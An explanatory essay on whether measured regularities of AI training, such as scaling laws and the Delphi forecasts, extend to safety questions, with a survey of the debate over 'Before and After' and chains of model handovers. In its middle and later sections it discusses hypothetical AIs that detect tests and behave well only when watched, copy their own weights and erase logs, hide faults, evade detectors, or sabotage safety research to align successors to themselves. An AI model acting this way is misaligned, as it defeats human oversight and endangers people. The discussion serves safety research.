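# Do Measured Regularities of AI Training Reach the Questions That Matter for Safety?

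## What are training regularities, and over what range were they measured?

Deep learning is the technique behind current AI systems such as chatbots, image generators and coding agents. It trains a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, by showing it examples and repeatedly adjusting the parameters so that its predictions improve. Nobody writes the finished network's behaviour by hand or can yet derive it from theory. Researchers have instead found training regularities by measurement. These are repeatable quantitative patterns in how networks learn or perform.

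Training regularities matter for AI safety because they may let developers predict something about a model before training it. Developers already use them to decide how to spend very large training budgets. Researchers disagree about whether they also apply to dangerous behaviour, largely because a catastrophe might arise under conditions that nobody has measured.

The best-known regularities are scaling laws, which are formulas, usually power laws, that relate a model's error to its size, its data or the computing power used to train it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) puts scaling laws in the same class as the "edge of stability", in which the curvature of the error surface around a network's current parameters rises until it reaches the limit for stable training at the chosen step size, and then hovers there. The paper compares such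 findings with the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Hooke. Kepler correctly described the shape of the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained it.

### The basic law and how to fit it

Loss is the average prediction error that training reduces. A language model reads text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each position assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its error at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The error is 0 if that probability was 1, about 0.69 if it was 1/2, and about 4.6 if it was 1/100. A model that has learned nothing and gives equal probability to each of 32,000 possible tokens has a loss of about 10.4.

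Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For a standard language model it comes to roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model with 6.7 billion parameters and 7 billion tokens needs about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. The basic scaling law connects the two quantities:

L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

Here L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) identifies E with the entropy of natural text, which is above zero because even a perfect reader cannot always guess the next word. The amplitude a sets the size of the avoidable part of the loss, and the exponent b sets how fast that part shrinks as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies the avoidable part by 10^(−b).

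The exponents are small. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, using a version of the formula without the floor. With that exponent, ten times the compute reduces the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute.

To fit such a law, researchers pick several small compute budgets. At each one they train models of different sizes and keep the lowest loss, because a model can be too small to learn much or so large that the budget covers too little text. Then they search for the E, a and b that bring the curve closest to those points. If they knew E, they could simply fit a straight line, because log(L − E) = log a − b log C. But they have to estimate E too, and an error in this floor also distorts the exponent b. When *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted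 the loss of six language models against their size, leaving out the floor changed the exponent by a factor of nearly two.

Small errors in a fitted curve also grow as it is extrapolated. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows that a bad measurement at the smallest or largest fitted scale distorts a forecast most, because the points at the ends of a line have the most effect on its slope. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, show that the uncertainty band widens with the logarithm of the distance from the fitted runs. The remedy is to hold back some runs and test whether the curve predicts them. *Predict before you train* (2026) did this for a model of particle-physics data. A law fitted only to runs below 10¹⁹ operations predicted the loss of five later models to within 1%, and those models used up to 113 times the compute of the largest fitted run.

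### What a fit holds fixed

In these experiments, researchers vary model size, the amount of data and compute, and hold nearly everything else fixed as they scale up a model family. The fixed choices are called the recipe, and they include the architecture, data mix, optimiser (the rule that turns errors into parameter changes) and settings. For example, Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the public description of one model in the Delphi family, specifies the design of the layers, a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a mix of web text, code and mathematical writing, an optimiser named AdamH, and a learning rate (the size of each parameter step) that climbs over the first tenth of training and falls to zero over the last fifth. Bryant and Liu (2026) explain in *Practical Scaling Laws* that any single fit is conditional on choices like these, and that the fitted constants absorb their effects.

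Changing one part of the training setup can greatly change a measured regularity. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should spend most of it on model size, making the model 5.5 times as large and using only 1.8 times as many training tokens. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by roughly 3.2 times. They traced the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan's group had used one schedule length for every run and taken measurements partway through long runs, which made shorter training look worse than it was. Hoffmann's group matched the schedule to the length of each run, and also measured larger models. Both groups found clear power laws, but between the two studies developers built a generation of models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

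The measured regime of a regularity is the range of models, data, settings and quantities over which somebody fitted or checked it. For example, Kaplan and colleagues measured average next-token loss for models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Extrapolation means using the fitted formula to predict a case outside the measured regime.

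Some limits on where a formula holds can be seen from the formula, while others can be found only by experiment. Bryant and Liu point out that the version Hoffmann's group fitted, for plentiful data with each token seen once, predicts that loss becomes infinite as the amount of data approaches zero. A real network's loss would level off near that of a model that has learned nothing. The formula also predicts that loss falls forever as a model grows on a fixed dataset, whereas real networks start to memorise the data and get worse.

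### Why "interpolation" is a slippery word

For a law with one variable, the difference between interpolation (predicting between old data points) and extrapolation (predicting beyond them) is clear. If the largest fitted run used 10²² operations, a prediction for a budget of 10²⁴ is an extrapolation. The distinction doesn't work for the inputs of a neural network, so it can't be used in general to separate safe predictions from risky ones.

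*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the usual geometric definition, under which a new point counts as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training points, meaning that it equals some weighted average of them. In a plane, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. In hundreds of dimensions, a new point nearly always falls outside the hull because there are so many directions in which it can do so. For points spread evenly through a ball of d dimensions, a theorem cited in the paper shows that a new point almost surely falls outside the hull if there are fewer than about 2^(d/2)/d training points. That threshold is already about 11 trillion points at d = 100, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

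Real photographs showed the same pattern. Using the internal features of a trained image network, Balestriero and colleagues found 90% of test images inside the hull with 10 feature dimensions, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. Image networks still classify the images outside the hull well. By this definition, nearly every success of deep learning is extrapolation, so being "outside the data" is not a sign that a network will fail.

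Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the answer depends on the space in which the hull is drawn. He compressed the activity of a 128-unit layer to 8 or even 4 dimensions without losing accuracy, and in that smaller space nearly all the test images lay inside the hull. But he also found that closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did, so both sides doubt that the hull marks where a model can be trusted. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) defines interpolation differently, as covering anything within the support of the training distribution, meaning any input that the distribution could have produced. Theorists use the word in a third sense when they speak of an "interpolation regime", in which a network has zero loss on its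 own training data.

A better question is whether the process that produced the regularity still operates in the new case. The particle-physics law held far beyond its fitted runs, presumably because nothing relevant had changed. The rule for dividing a budget between model size and data shifted with the learning-rate schedule, even though the two groups' model sizes overlapped. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, offers gravity as the standard to aim for, because the force at the Earth's surface also keeps the Moon in orbit, so predictions from one setting apply in the other. He thinks most predictions in deep learning hold only in closely related settings, with scaling laws a partial exception. But a good fit does not reveal the process behind it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) remarks that power laws summarise a regime without identifying its mechanism.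 Judging whether the mechanism carries over requires other evidence.

### A law about many models, and one model facing new inputs

People often confuse two kinds of prediction. One is predicting, from the losses of small models, what loss a larger model that does not exist yet will reach on the same kind of text. The other is predicting what a finished model will do with inputs unlike those it trained on.

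In a toy case, *Exactness at Inference* (2026) trains small networks to reproduce y = x² for x between −3 and 3. The networks approximate the curve with straight segments, and more data improves the fit within that range by placing the segments better. Beyond x = 3 there are no more segments, so the network extends the last one. If that line leaves the curve at x = 3 with a slope of about 6, it reaches about 51 at x = 10, where the correct value is 100.

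By the approximation bound that Zhao and Ren set out, doubling the number of well-placed pieces in a network cuts its worst error between −3 and 3 to about a quarter. This scaling law is dependable. Someone who had measured it on networks with 4, 8 and 16 pieces could correctly forecast the error of a network with 1,000 pieces over that range, but the network would still be wrong by about half at x = 10.

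Researchers can connect the two questions by measuring many models on unfamiliar text. Kaplan and colleagues did this with books and Wikipedia, and found that loss on these texts fell along with loss on the training distribution, staying above it by a roughly constant amount. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), however, found that extra compute helps more on some kinds of test text than on others. Both results cover only the kinds of text that researchers collected.

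### Five ways to leave the measured regime

A new case can fall outside the measured range in five ways. Each requires different evidence, and a single case may combine several.

The new model may have *greater capability* than any that researchers measured. Scaling laws are designed for this case, since their curves can be extended to larger amounts of compute, but the trends sometimes reverse. For example, Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge if a bet was worth taking given its odds, when the actual result suggests the opposite. Accuracy on it had been falling as models grew. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) records that GPT-4 reversed this trend, although the company's forecast of the same model's average loss, based on runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, was accurate.

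*Unfamiliar inputs* can cause a model to fail even when the model has not changed. A difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it later receives is called distribution shift. Nguyen cites a well-known study in which image classifiers recognised cows far more readily against grass than on a beach, because the networks had learned to detect cows partly by the grass. He adds that there is no robust test for whether an input is outside the training distribution.

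In an *agentic setting*, a model takes many actions with tools toward a goal, alone or with other models. The Delphi law concerns the loss of models that Marin trained only to predict text, with no instruction or safety training. Suppose a developer turned one of these models into a coding agent and had it repair a program over 100 steps. Each action would change the files that the model reads next, so its own mistakes would become part of its input. If each step independently had a 99% chance of success, the whole job would succeed only 37% of the time. An agent that noticed and undid its errors would do much better, but we can't predict from a model's loss on human-written text whether it would do this. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the *International AI Safety Report* that leading systems still had difficulty recovering from basic errors in longer workflows.

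Then there are *real options for catastrophe*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "dangerous input" for a situation that gives an AI such an option. For example, an AI that runs a data centre's security might actually be able to copy its own parameters to outside machines and erase the logs. Developers can build a mock-up of this situation, perhaps with exactly the same text, but the mock-up lacks the consequences, and a model that detects the difference may act differently. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before. Researchers also can't collect a sample of the real cases and fit a curve to it, because a bad result would be a catastrophe.

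The last departure is to *a different quantity*. The model, inputs and setting may all stay the same while the question moves from an average to the rare worst cases in the tail of a distribution. Loss is an average, and Simon and colleagues describe the emerging theory of deep learning as one that favours accurate average-case predictions over worst-case guarantees. When OpenAI forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems, it had to leave out those that small models almost never solved, because very low success rates are hard or impossible to estimate. Rare harms are hard to measure for the same reason. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of a million, a test of 10,000 conversations will miss it 99 times out of 100. At 100 million conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times daily.

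## Why might catastrophic failures lie outside that range?

A failure that happens once in a million conversations is hard to measure, but a developer could run a hundred million conversations and count. Some researchers think even this method cannot measure the failures that matter most. They worry about an AI that is capable enough to take control from people and has a real chance to do it, and no developer can give an AI that chance as a test. If they are right, a training regularity could be accurate everywhere anyone has checked it and still be little help in deciding whether such an AI is safe.

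The argument has three premises:

1. A fitted pattern supports a claim about a new case only if the conditions that produced the pattern still hold there.
2. A catastrophe would need capabilities and options that are absent from every safe test.
3. Nobody can safely test an AI that has those capabilities and options.

It would follow that no pattern fitted on safe tests supports a claim about whether an AI will cause a catastrophe.

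Few people dispute the premise about conditions, and both the particle-physics law and the rule for dividing a training budget support it. The premise about testing is nearly true by definition, because a test that gave an AI a real chance to cause a catastrophe would not be safe.

The argument therefore depends on the premise about missing capabilities and options. Every new case differs from the old ones in some way, and some differences don't matter, such as running a model on a date when it has never been run before. For the argument to work, having real options must change how an AI behaves, and safe tests must fail to reveal the change. This is a factual claim about AI, and people who accept the rest of the argument disagree about whether it is true.

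Suppose a developer tests five generations of models by giving them a simulated chance to copy their own parameters to an outside machine. The share that try it halves with each generation, from 16% to 1%, so the trend predicts 0.5% for the next. Two explanations fit these results equally well. Each generation may be less inclined to escape, in which case the prediction probably holds for real chances too. Or each generation may be better at recognizing a simulated test, and the share that would take a real chance may still be 16% or higher.

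### Before and After

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave one version of the argument in 2022, which he called the "sharp left turn". He predicted that an AI's capabilities would at some point start to work across many new domains at once, but that the good behaviour it had learned in training would not carry over to them. He reasoned that problem-solving skill generalises because it gets better results nearly everywhere, while nothing similar pushes an AI back toward the goals its developers wanted.

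A later version of the argument doesn't need a sudden jump in capability. Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, set it out in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Before" is the time when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. "After" is the time when a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could do so if it preferred to. Developers have to align the AI (make it reliably act as they intend) Before, and that alignment has to hold After. The AI's view of its own situation also changes between the two, because it correctly sees killing everyone as a realistic option only After.

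Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country. Someone might try him out first as mock dictator of a town. But Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up and refuse him the job. An ambitious Bob and a public-spirited Bob would both behave well, so the trial is little evidence of what Bob would do with an army. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who had to decide how much power to give people he had only known as his subjects.

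*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) uses a loan example to show why more testing might not help. Lending somebody ten dollars is a poor way to find out if they can be trusted with a billion. Suppose the odds are 4 to 1 that a new treasurer is honest. An honest treasurer returns a ten-dollar loan, and so does a dishonest one who is waiting for the billion. Each returned loan multiplies the odds by the chance that an honest treasurer would return it, divided by the chance that a dishonest one would. Both chances are 1, so a perfectly regular record of a thousand returned loans leaves the odds at 4 to 1 and gives no information about what the treasurer would do with the billion.

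Developers could build a convincing mock-up of a chance to take over and train the AI to turn it down. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on an AI dumb enough to fall for it, and that the AI that matters later won't be. They add that believing somebody who says you have a weapon is different from having built the weapon yourself and understanding it in detail. Developers might still predict how the AI would think if the option were real, but they would be relying on a theory of AI cognition that nobody had tested in that condition. If the AI designs its own successors, developers also need a theory of how minds change from one generation to the next.

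A capable AI could still be unsure whether an opportunity to misbehave is real, and it might behave well in case the opportunity is a test. This protects people only while the AI remains unsure, and an AI that had built its own escape route would have little doubt that the route was real.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point to Newtonian mechanics, which gave accurate predictions for two centuries but fails near the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who offer Earth great wealth if it completes one interstellar delivery and destruction if it fails. Scientists with extensive evidence for Newtonian mechanics would want to accept, which would be a mistake.

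The example also supports the other side. Newton's formula for momentum is too low by a factor of 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. At a tenth of the speed of light the error is 0.5%, and at nine tenths the true momentum is 2.3 times the predicted one. The aliens' bargain is deadly because it doesn't let engineers raise the speed in stages and measure carefully, which would show them the error growing long before it ruined a delivery.

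Yudkowsky argues that working in stages and running tests often isn't enough, even for people who understand their machines. In 1993, NASA lost contact with its $813 million Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines over eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and had flown earlier probes, but no test on Earth had reproduced eleven months of weightlessness. Yudkowsky argues that the step from today's AI to superintelligence is much larger than the step from a vacuum chamber to space, and that developers understand AI far less well than NASA understood space.

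Historical examples don't establish how likely a first attempt is to fail, because some first attempts succeed. Yudkowsky cites France's Maginot Line, which German troops bypassed through the Ardennes in 1940, as a plan that failed its only real test. Germany's plan succeeded, though, and as one commenter on *Irretrievability* noted, war gives both sides only one try.

### Generalization without room for mistakes

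In the sixth essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers train and test an AI on safe inputs, and it must then behave safely on dangerous inputs, where a bad enough failure leaves nobody able to try again. He doesn't think such generalization is always hard. For example, he is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance, and the first crewed Moon landing worked.

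He thinks five further problems make the AI case harder. Developers may misjudge behaviour even on safe inputs, and rewarding a lie they failed to spot may teach the AI to lie. They may recognise good behaviour and still be unable to produce it, as with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. They lack access to some harmless inputs, such as a world in which somebody really has cured cancer, or enough tasks that take many months each. The AI may be working against them, for example by hiding what it can do. And they can't read its reasoning from its internal workings well enough to predict what it will do next.

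The access problem gets worse as AI improves. Developers can safely let a weak model browse the web during a test, but not a model that could break into most computers. They therefore have to test the stronger model in fewer settings, even though stronger models need broader testing.

These problems explain why the friend and the Moon landing are easier cases. People know a good deal about human motives, and have usually watched a friend for years in situations where the friend had no reason to pretend. The Apollo engineers understood gravity and rocket engines, and two months before the landing the crew of Apollo 10 rehearsed the descent to about 15 kilometres above the surface. The engineers also did not have to consider whether the thing they were studying was deceiving them.

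That last difference probably matters most for fitted patterns. A falling fault rate is usually good news for an engineer, but if an AI is hiding faults, the rate may be falling only because the AI is hiding them better. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to deal with deception first. If they could rule it out, something else about dangerous inputs might still break the AI's good behaviour, but they could study similar changes safely. For instance, they might give a model a powerful new tool inside a sealed computer system and see whether it still follows instructions.

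Carlsmith also argues that an AI needs to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every one that anyone could invent. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he compares this with image classifiers, which people can fool with specially altered pictures but which are still reliable enough for many uses. He thinks current models' good behaviour carries over fairly well to somewhat unfamiliar inputs, and he criticises pessimists who count the bad surprises as evidence and ignore the good ones. Still, he calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs to turn down power if their motives are strange.

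The image comparison is limited because average accuracy, which makes classifiers useful, is the wrong measure of catastrophic risk, even if the inputs are similar. A classifier that mislabels one cat in a thousand is still good because the other 999 labels keep their value, but an AI that turns down 999 real chances to take over and accepts the thousandth is a disaster.

### Is the difference a relevant one?

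Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accepts that the regime in which mistakes are survivable differs from the one in which they are fatal, but replies that the two might be similar in the relevant respects. He points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, although nobody tested it there. Having to test a system without some condition X and then rely on it with X is therefore not enough reason to distrust it, because the same is true of the machine.

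Some American machines do fail in Australia, which makes his example better than it looks. American sockets supply 120 volts and Australian ones 230, so a hair dryer made only for the American supply may burn out, while a phone charger built for both voltages will work. Anyone who understands mains electricity can tell which device will fail before plugging it in, and can ignore the many other differences between the countries. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI that identifies which differences matter.

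Shlegeris thinks the main reason to fear the moment when an AI becomes able to take over is that it might be working against its developers, who would then see a problem only if the AI failed to hide it. If they had good grounds to think it was not working against them, he would see much less reason to expect trouble at that moment. He agrees that it would be foolish to give AIs more and more power merely because they had not misused the little they had before.

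Yudkowsky doubts that there is only one relevant difference between the survivable regime and the fatal one. His illustration has two dozen. Careful developers notice earlier signs of twelve, anticipate and test for six more, and are surprised by the last six. If the surprises break a third of the developers' solutions, he concludes, everyone dies. Shlegeris replies that he sees no reason to expect two dozen changes, because machine learning doesn't usually have many such large discontinuities.

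The dispute depends on how many safeguards have to work and whether they fail together, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose developers have three safeguards, each with a two-thirds chance of surviving the surprises. If they fail independently and all three have to work, the chance of safety is (2/3)³, or about 30%. If they fail independently and any one is enough, because it can raise the alarm in time, the chance is 1 − (1/3)³, or about 96%. If any surprise that defeats one defeats all three, the chance is 67%, the same as with a single safeguard. An AI that understood the safeguards would look for a surprise that defeats them all.

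Shlegeris also argues in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025) that superintelligence may arrive in a world unlike today's, after years of experience with powerful but weaker AI. Yudkowsky and Soares need to assume that these differences don't matter to conclude that everyone will die, and he finds almost no argument for this assumption in their book. They therefore treat the differences between Before and After as decisive, but those between today and the eve of After as unimportant. Both views could be true, but they need separate evidence.

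### Would smaller failures come first?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, thinks we will learn from experience much of what we can't learn from tests. He expects capabilities to grow continuously and companies to use each new model for longer and more important work. His version of the dictator story has many Bobs. One does an intern's job, later ones manage teams, and eventually one might become the real mayor of a town. If AI were heading for catastrophe, he would expect to see increasingly large failures along the way.

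Barak argues that for no failure to appear, a model would have to secretly pursue its own goals, care about nothing short of taking over the world, and identify so strongly with future models that it would wait for one of them to act. It would also have to hide all this perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak can't rule this out, but he finds it highly unlikely.

In the treasurer example, much depends on the word "perfectly". If a dishonest treasurer never slips, a thousand returned loans leave the odds of honesty at 4 to 1. If he has just a 1% chance of keeping each loan, his chance of returning all thousand is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, and a clean record would raise the odds to more than 90,000 to 1. So Barak is right that tests become very informative if concealment is even slightly imperfect, provided that the slips are independent and somebody notices them.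 A treasurer who steals only when nobody is counting the money could also have a clean record.

Barak also objects to the book's story, in which an AI called Sable becomes dangerous during a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips. He doesn't believe that an alignment method would work one day and fail completely after such a run. Shlegeris similarly argued in his review that a company with a new way to run an AI at larger scale would probably scale up in steps, if only for practical reasons. He added that if the company were as careless as he expects, going slowly might not have saved it.

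Pessimists can reply, without assuming sudden jumps, that developers may improve their methods after each small failure but cannot test them against a real chance of takeover until one exists. The Mars Observer spacecraft travelled to Mars continuously and was still lost. At earlier stages, a takeover may have, say, a 1% chance of success, and a reckless AI may try it and give people a warning. A cautious AI would wait for better odds, and it would remain if developers removed only the reckless ones.

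People might also see the failures and patch them badly. A company finds a problem, doesn't have time to understand it, and trains the model until the problem mostly disappears from its tests. Suppose a model has 100 harmful habits and the tests can detect 80. If training removes those 80, the measured failure rate falls to zero, but the 20 habits that the tests can't detect remain. The company then builds a more capable model and repeats the process. Barak accepts part of this. He says people might explain away a series of growing failures and end up in a very bad place, but he would describe that as having many shots and missing them all.

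Some of the disagreement comes from people rebutting claims their opponents don't make. A commenter on *Irretrievability* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who accused Yudkowsky of sliding from "you have to get alignment right on the first 'critical' try" to the claim that nobody can learn anything beforehand. Yudkowsky rejects the second claim and says that NASA would have failed much earlier without its experience. His defenders in the same discussion say the question is whether developers can learn enough beforehand.

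The disagreement is therefore one of degree. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, holds that each level of AI capability brings some chance of irreversible catastrophe, and that work with weaker AIs can substantially change that chance. He says he can't tell from the historical analogies by how much. A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED* finds the pessimistic case plausible even without a radical discontinuity, but sees no argument that it is certain. Judging by the arguments alone, that seems right, because they show how a long safe record could mislead people but not how likely it is to do so.

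### A chain of handovers

If each step is small, each aligned model might be able to help align the next. Supporters of this plan compare it to mathematical induction. People start with a model they can check, use it to check a slightly more capable one, and carry on, so nobody has to supervise a superintelligence directly. But the plan works only if every step succeeds. As Carlsmith says, people also get only one try at a later move to new dangerous inputs, though early success is some evidence for the method and the AI's help may make later moves safer.

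Suppose there are 20 handovers between a model that people can check and a superintelligence, and each has the same chance p of passing on good behaviour, given that all the earlier ones did. The chance that all 20 pass it on is p²⁰.

| Reliability of each handover | Chance that all 20 hold |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |
| 99.95% | 99% |

The numbers are illustrative, as nobody knows how many handovers there would be or how reliable they are. Still, "almost always works" is a weak guarantee over a long chain, and the reliability would be hard to establish by counting. To be 95% confident that a handover fails less than once in 2,000 times, developers would need about 6,000 handovers without a failure, and the whole chain has only 20.

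Multiplying the figures is correct if 95% is the chance of success *given that every earlier handover succeeded*. If it is the average reliability of a single handover, multiplying assumes that failures are independent, and they may not be. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the alignment method has a basic flaw that ruins every handover, and no other risk. Each handover is then 95% reliable, but so is the whole chain, because if the first handover succeeds, the rest do too. Shared causes of failure can therefore raise the chain's chance of success well above 36%.

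A shared flaw might have no effect until a model is capable enough to exploit it, in which case 19 successes would be almost no evidence about the twentieth attempt. A commenter on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* describes an AI that decides to do six-month tasks safely but to defect once people ask it to create its successor. Its record on the tasks could be excellent, but extrapolating from that record would wrongly predict that it would create its successor safely too.

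Reliability may also change along the chain. Suppose the first ten handovers are 99.9% reliable and the last ten only 95%. Someone who measured the first ten and assumed the rest were the same would forecast a 98% chance that all twenty would succeed, when the true chance is 59%. Developers made the same kind of extrapolation error about model size, but here there may be no later study to correct it.

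Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, gives a reason to expect such a decline. He agrees that AI progress is smooth but thinks it is exponential, so the gap between one model and the next keeps growing. His critics answer that the size of the gap depends on the unit. If the length of task that a model can finish goes from 1 hour to 4, 16 and 64, the gaps in hours are 3, 12 and 48, but each model can finish tasks four times as long as the last one could. One critic adds that chess computers gained a steady 400 rating points or so a decade while their hardware became hundreds of times faster. More frequent releases would also make the gaps smaller. The chain depends on how well one model can check the next, which none of these units measures.

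Repair reduces this risk. If developers catch and fix nine out of ten failed handovers before they do lasting harm, a 5% failure rate becomes 0.5%, and the chance that 20 handovers hold rises from 36% to 90%. This is the strongest part of the gradual-progress reply, since it requires people to notice most failures rather than prevent them all. But it depends on the failures staying visible. Hubinger's main fear is that a misaligned model doing safety research could sabotage it and align its successor to itself instead of to people. Such a model would not need the power to take over the world, because it could leave that to a successor. It would therefore have a dangerous option from the handover itself, perhaps long before anyone thought that After had begun.

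Detecting the plan might not be enough to stop it. Hubinger thinks people could reliably detect that a model is misaligned and still have no good way to fix it. They could train the model until the detector stopped flagging it, but the model might learn only to evade the detector.

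## How far ahead has training loss been predicted?

Some fitted patterns continue far past the data used to fit them, and the best documented is average loss. The earliest evidence mostly showed that curves fit existing data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues reported that some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, but they fitted those trends after collecting all the data, so this is weaker evidence about forecasting than it seems. A harder test is to fit the curve on models trained with little compute, record its prediction for a model that needs much more, and then train that model.

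OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's loss shortly after the training run started, without using the run's early results. It used a scaling law fitted to much smaller models, with a floor below which more compute can't push the loss. The test text was OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. If the exponent is 0.05, the ten-thousandfold gap in compute removes 37% of the loss above the floor, so the forecast could have been far off. Outsiders can't refit the curve, because OpenAI kept GPT-4's size, compute and data secret and its chart gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

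### Delphi

In 2026, Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, made a forecast that outsiders can check. Its Delphi models all use one recipe that turns a compute budget into a complete training plan.

Such a recipe has to set fixed rules for changing some settings with scale, because a learning rate that suits a small model may ruin the training of a large one. One of Delphi's rules multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. The factor is 0.74 for a model trained on 7 billion tokens and 0.19 for the largest model, trained on 628 billion. The optimiser also holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant, which removes one setting that developers would otherwise have to retune. Marin put a lot of work into settings like these. *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026), which reuses the project's records, counts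 3,737 small trials that varied seven optimiser settings.

Marin fitted its law to the family's 81 small models, whose budgets span a factor of 100, from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations. It then forecast the loss for a run of 10²³ operations, about 333 times the largest of those budgets, and recorded the forecast before the result existed. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the larger model has 25 billion parameters, and its final loss came within 0.2% of the forecast.

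Recording the forecast first matters a great deal here because scaling-law fits leave room for hindsight. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four published sets of runs, including Delphi's, using the standard five-constant law, which has separate terms for model size and training tokens. For each set, they searched for other curves that fitted at least as well as the one the usual procedure returns, and extended them to 300 times the largest compute. The curves differed in how much compute they predicted a given loss would require, by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Somebody who already knew the answer could probably have found a curve to match it, but Marin recorded its forecast before the result was known.

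The accuracy of a forecast from the small runs also depended on the method. Li and Liu compared several methods on seven large Delphi runs: three at 10²¹ operations, three at 10²² and one at 10²³. Marin's forecasts missed by 0.018 nats on average (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). The standard five-constant law, fitted to the 81 small runs, missed by 0.149, about eight times as much. Li and Liu's own tool, which uses a general predictor for tables of numbers to correct an ordinary scaling law, missed by only 0.009, but they applied it after the results were public. Its error also rose from about 0.005 at the two smaller compute budgets to 0.032 at the largest.

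Marin also forecast scores on three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), HumanEval (short programming problems) and GSM8K (school maths word problems). Delphi models trained with less than about 10²¹ operations score near chance, so there is almost no trend to extend. Marin therefore first forecast a quantity that improves smoothly even while the score barely changes. For multiple-choice questions this is the log-probability of each choice, and for written answers it is the number of bits per byte the model needs to encode the text. Marin then converted that quantity into a score, using an S-shaped curve fitted to models from outside the Delphi family.

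To see why the first step helps, suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and a wrong one 30%. A larger model raises the right answer to 20% and leaves the wrong one at 30%. Both models get the question wrong, but the log-probability of the right answer has risen from −2.3 to −1.6. The second step requires that other people have already built models that get such questions right. A developer with the most capable model would have no stronger models to use.

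Extrapolating the scores directly works much worse. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted a standard curve to Delphi's GSM8K scores. Even with models trained using up to 10²² operations in the fit, the curve's prediction for the largest model was 12 points below the 25.9% it achieved. Giving small models help with the problems, which raised their scores above zero, brought the prediction within 3 points. Marin had forecast the same large model's loss almost exactly.

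### What 300 times the compute buys

It is fairer to compare a forecast error, such as 0.2%, with the drop in loss than with the loss itself, because even a large increase in compute lowers loss only modestly. By the basic law, 300 times the compute multiplies the avoidable loss by 300^(−b). The avoidable loss therefore falls by about 25% if the exponent b is 0.05, and by about 20% if b is 0.04. The floor doesn't change, so the total loss falls by a smaller percentage.

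Round numbers show roughly how Delphi does on this test. If the final loss is 2.3 nats and the floor is 1.5, as Marin assumed in its law for a later model, the avoidable part of the loss ends at 0.8. With b = 0.05, that part starts at 1.06, so the total loss falls from 2.56 to 2.30, a drop of 0.26.

| Error as a share of final loss | Error as a share of the movement | Extra compute that would make up the difference |
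|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| 1% | 9% | 76% |
| 11% (forecasting no improvement) | 100% | 300 times as much in total |

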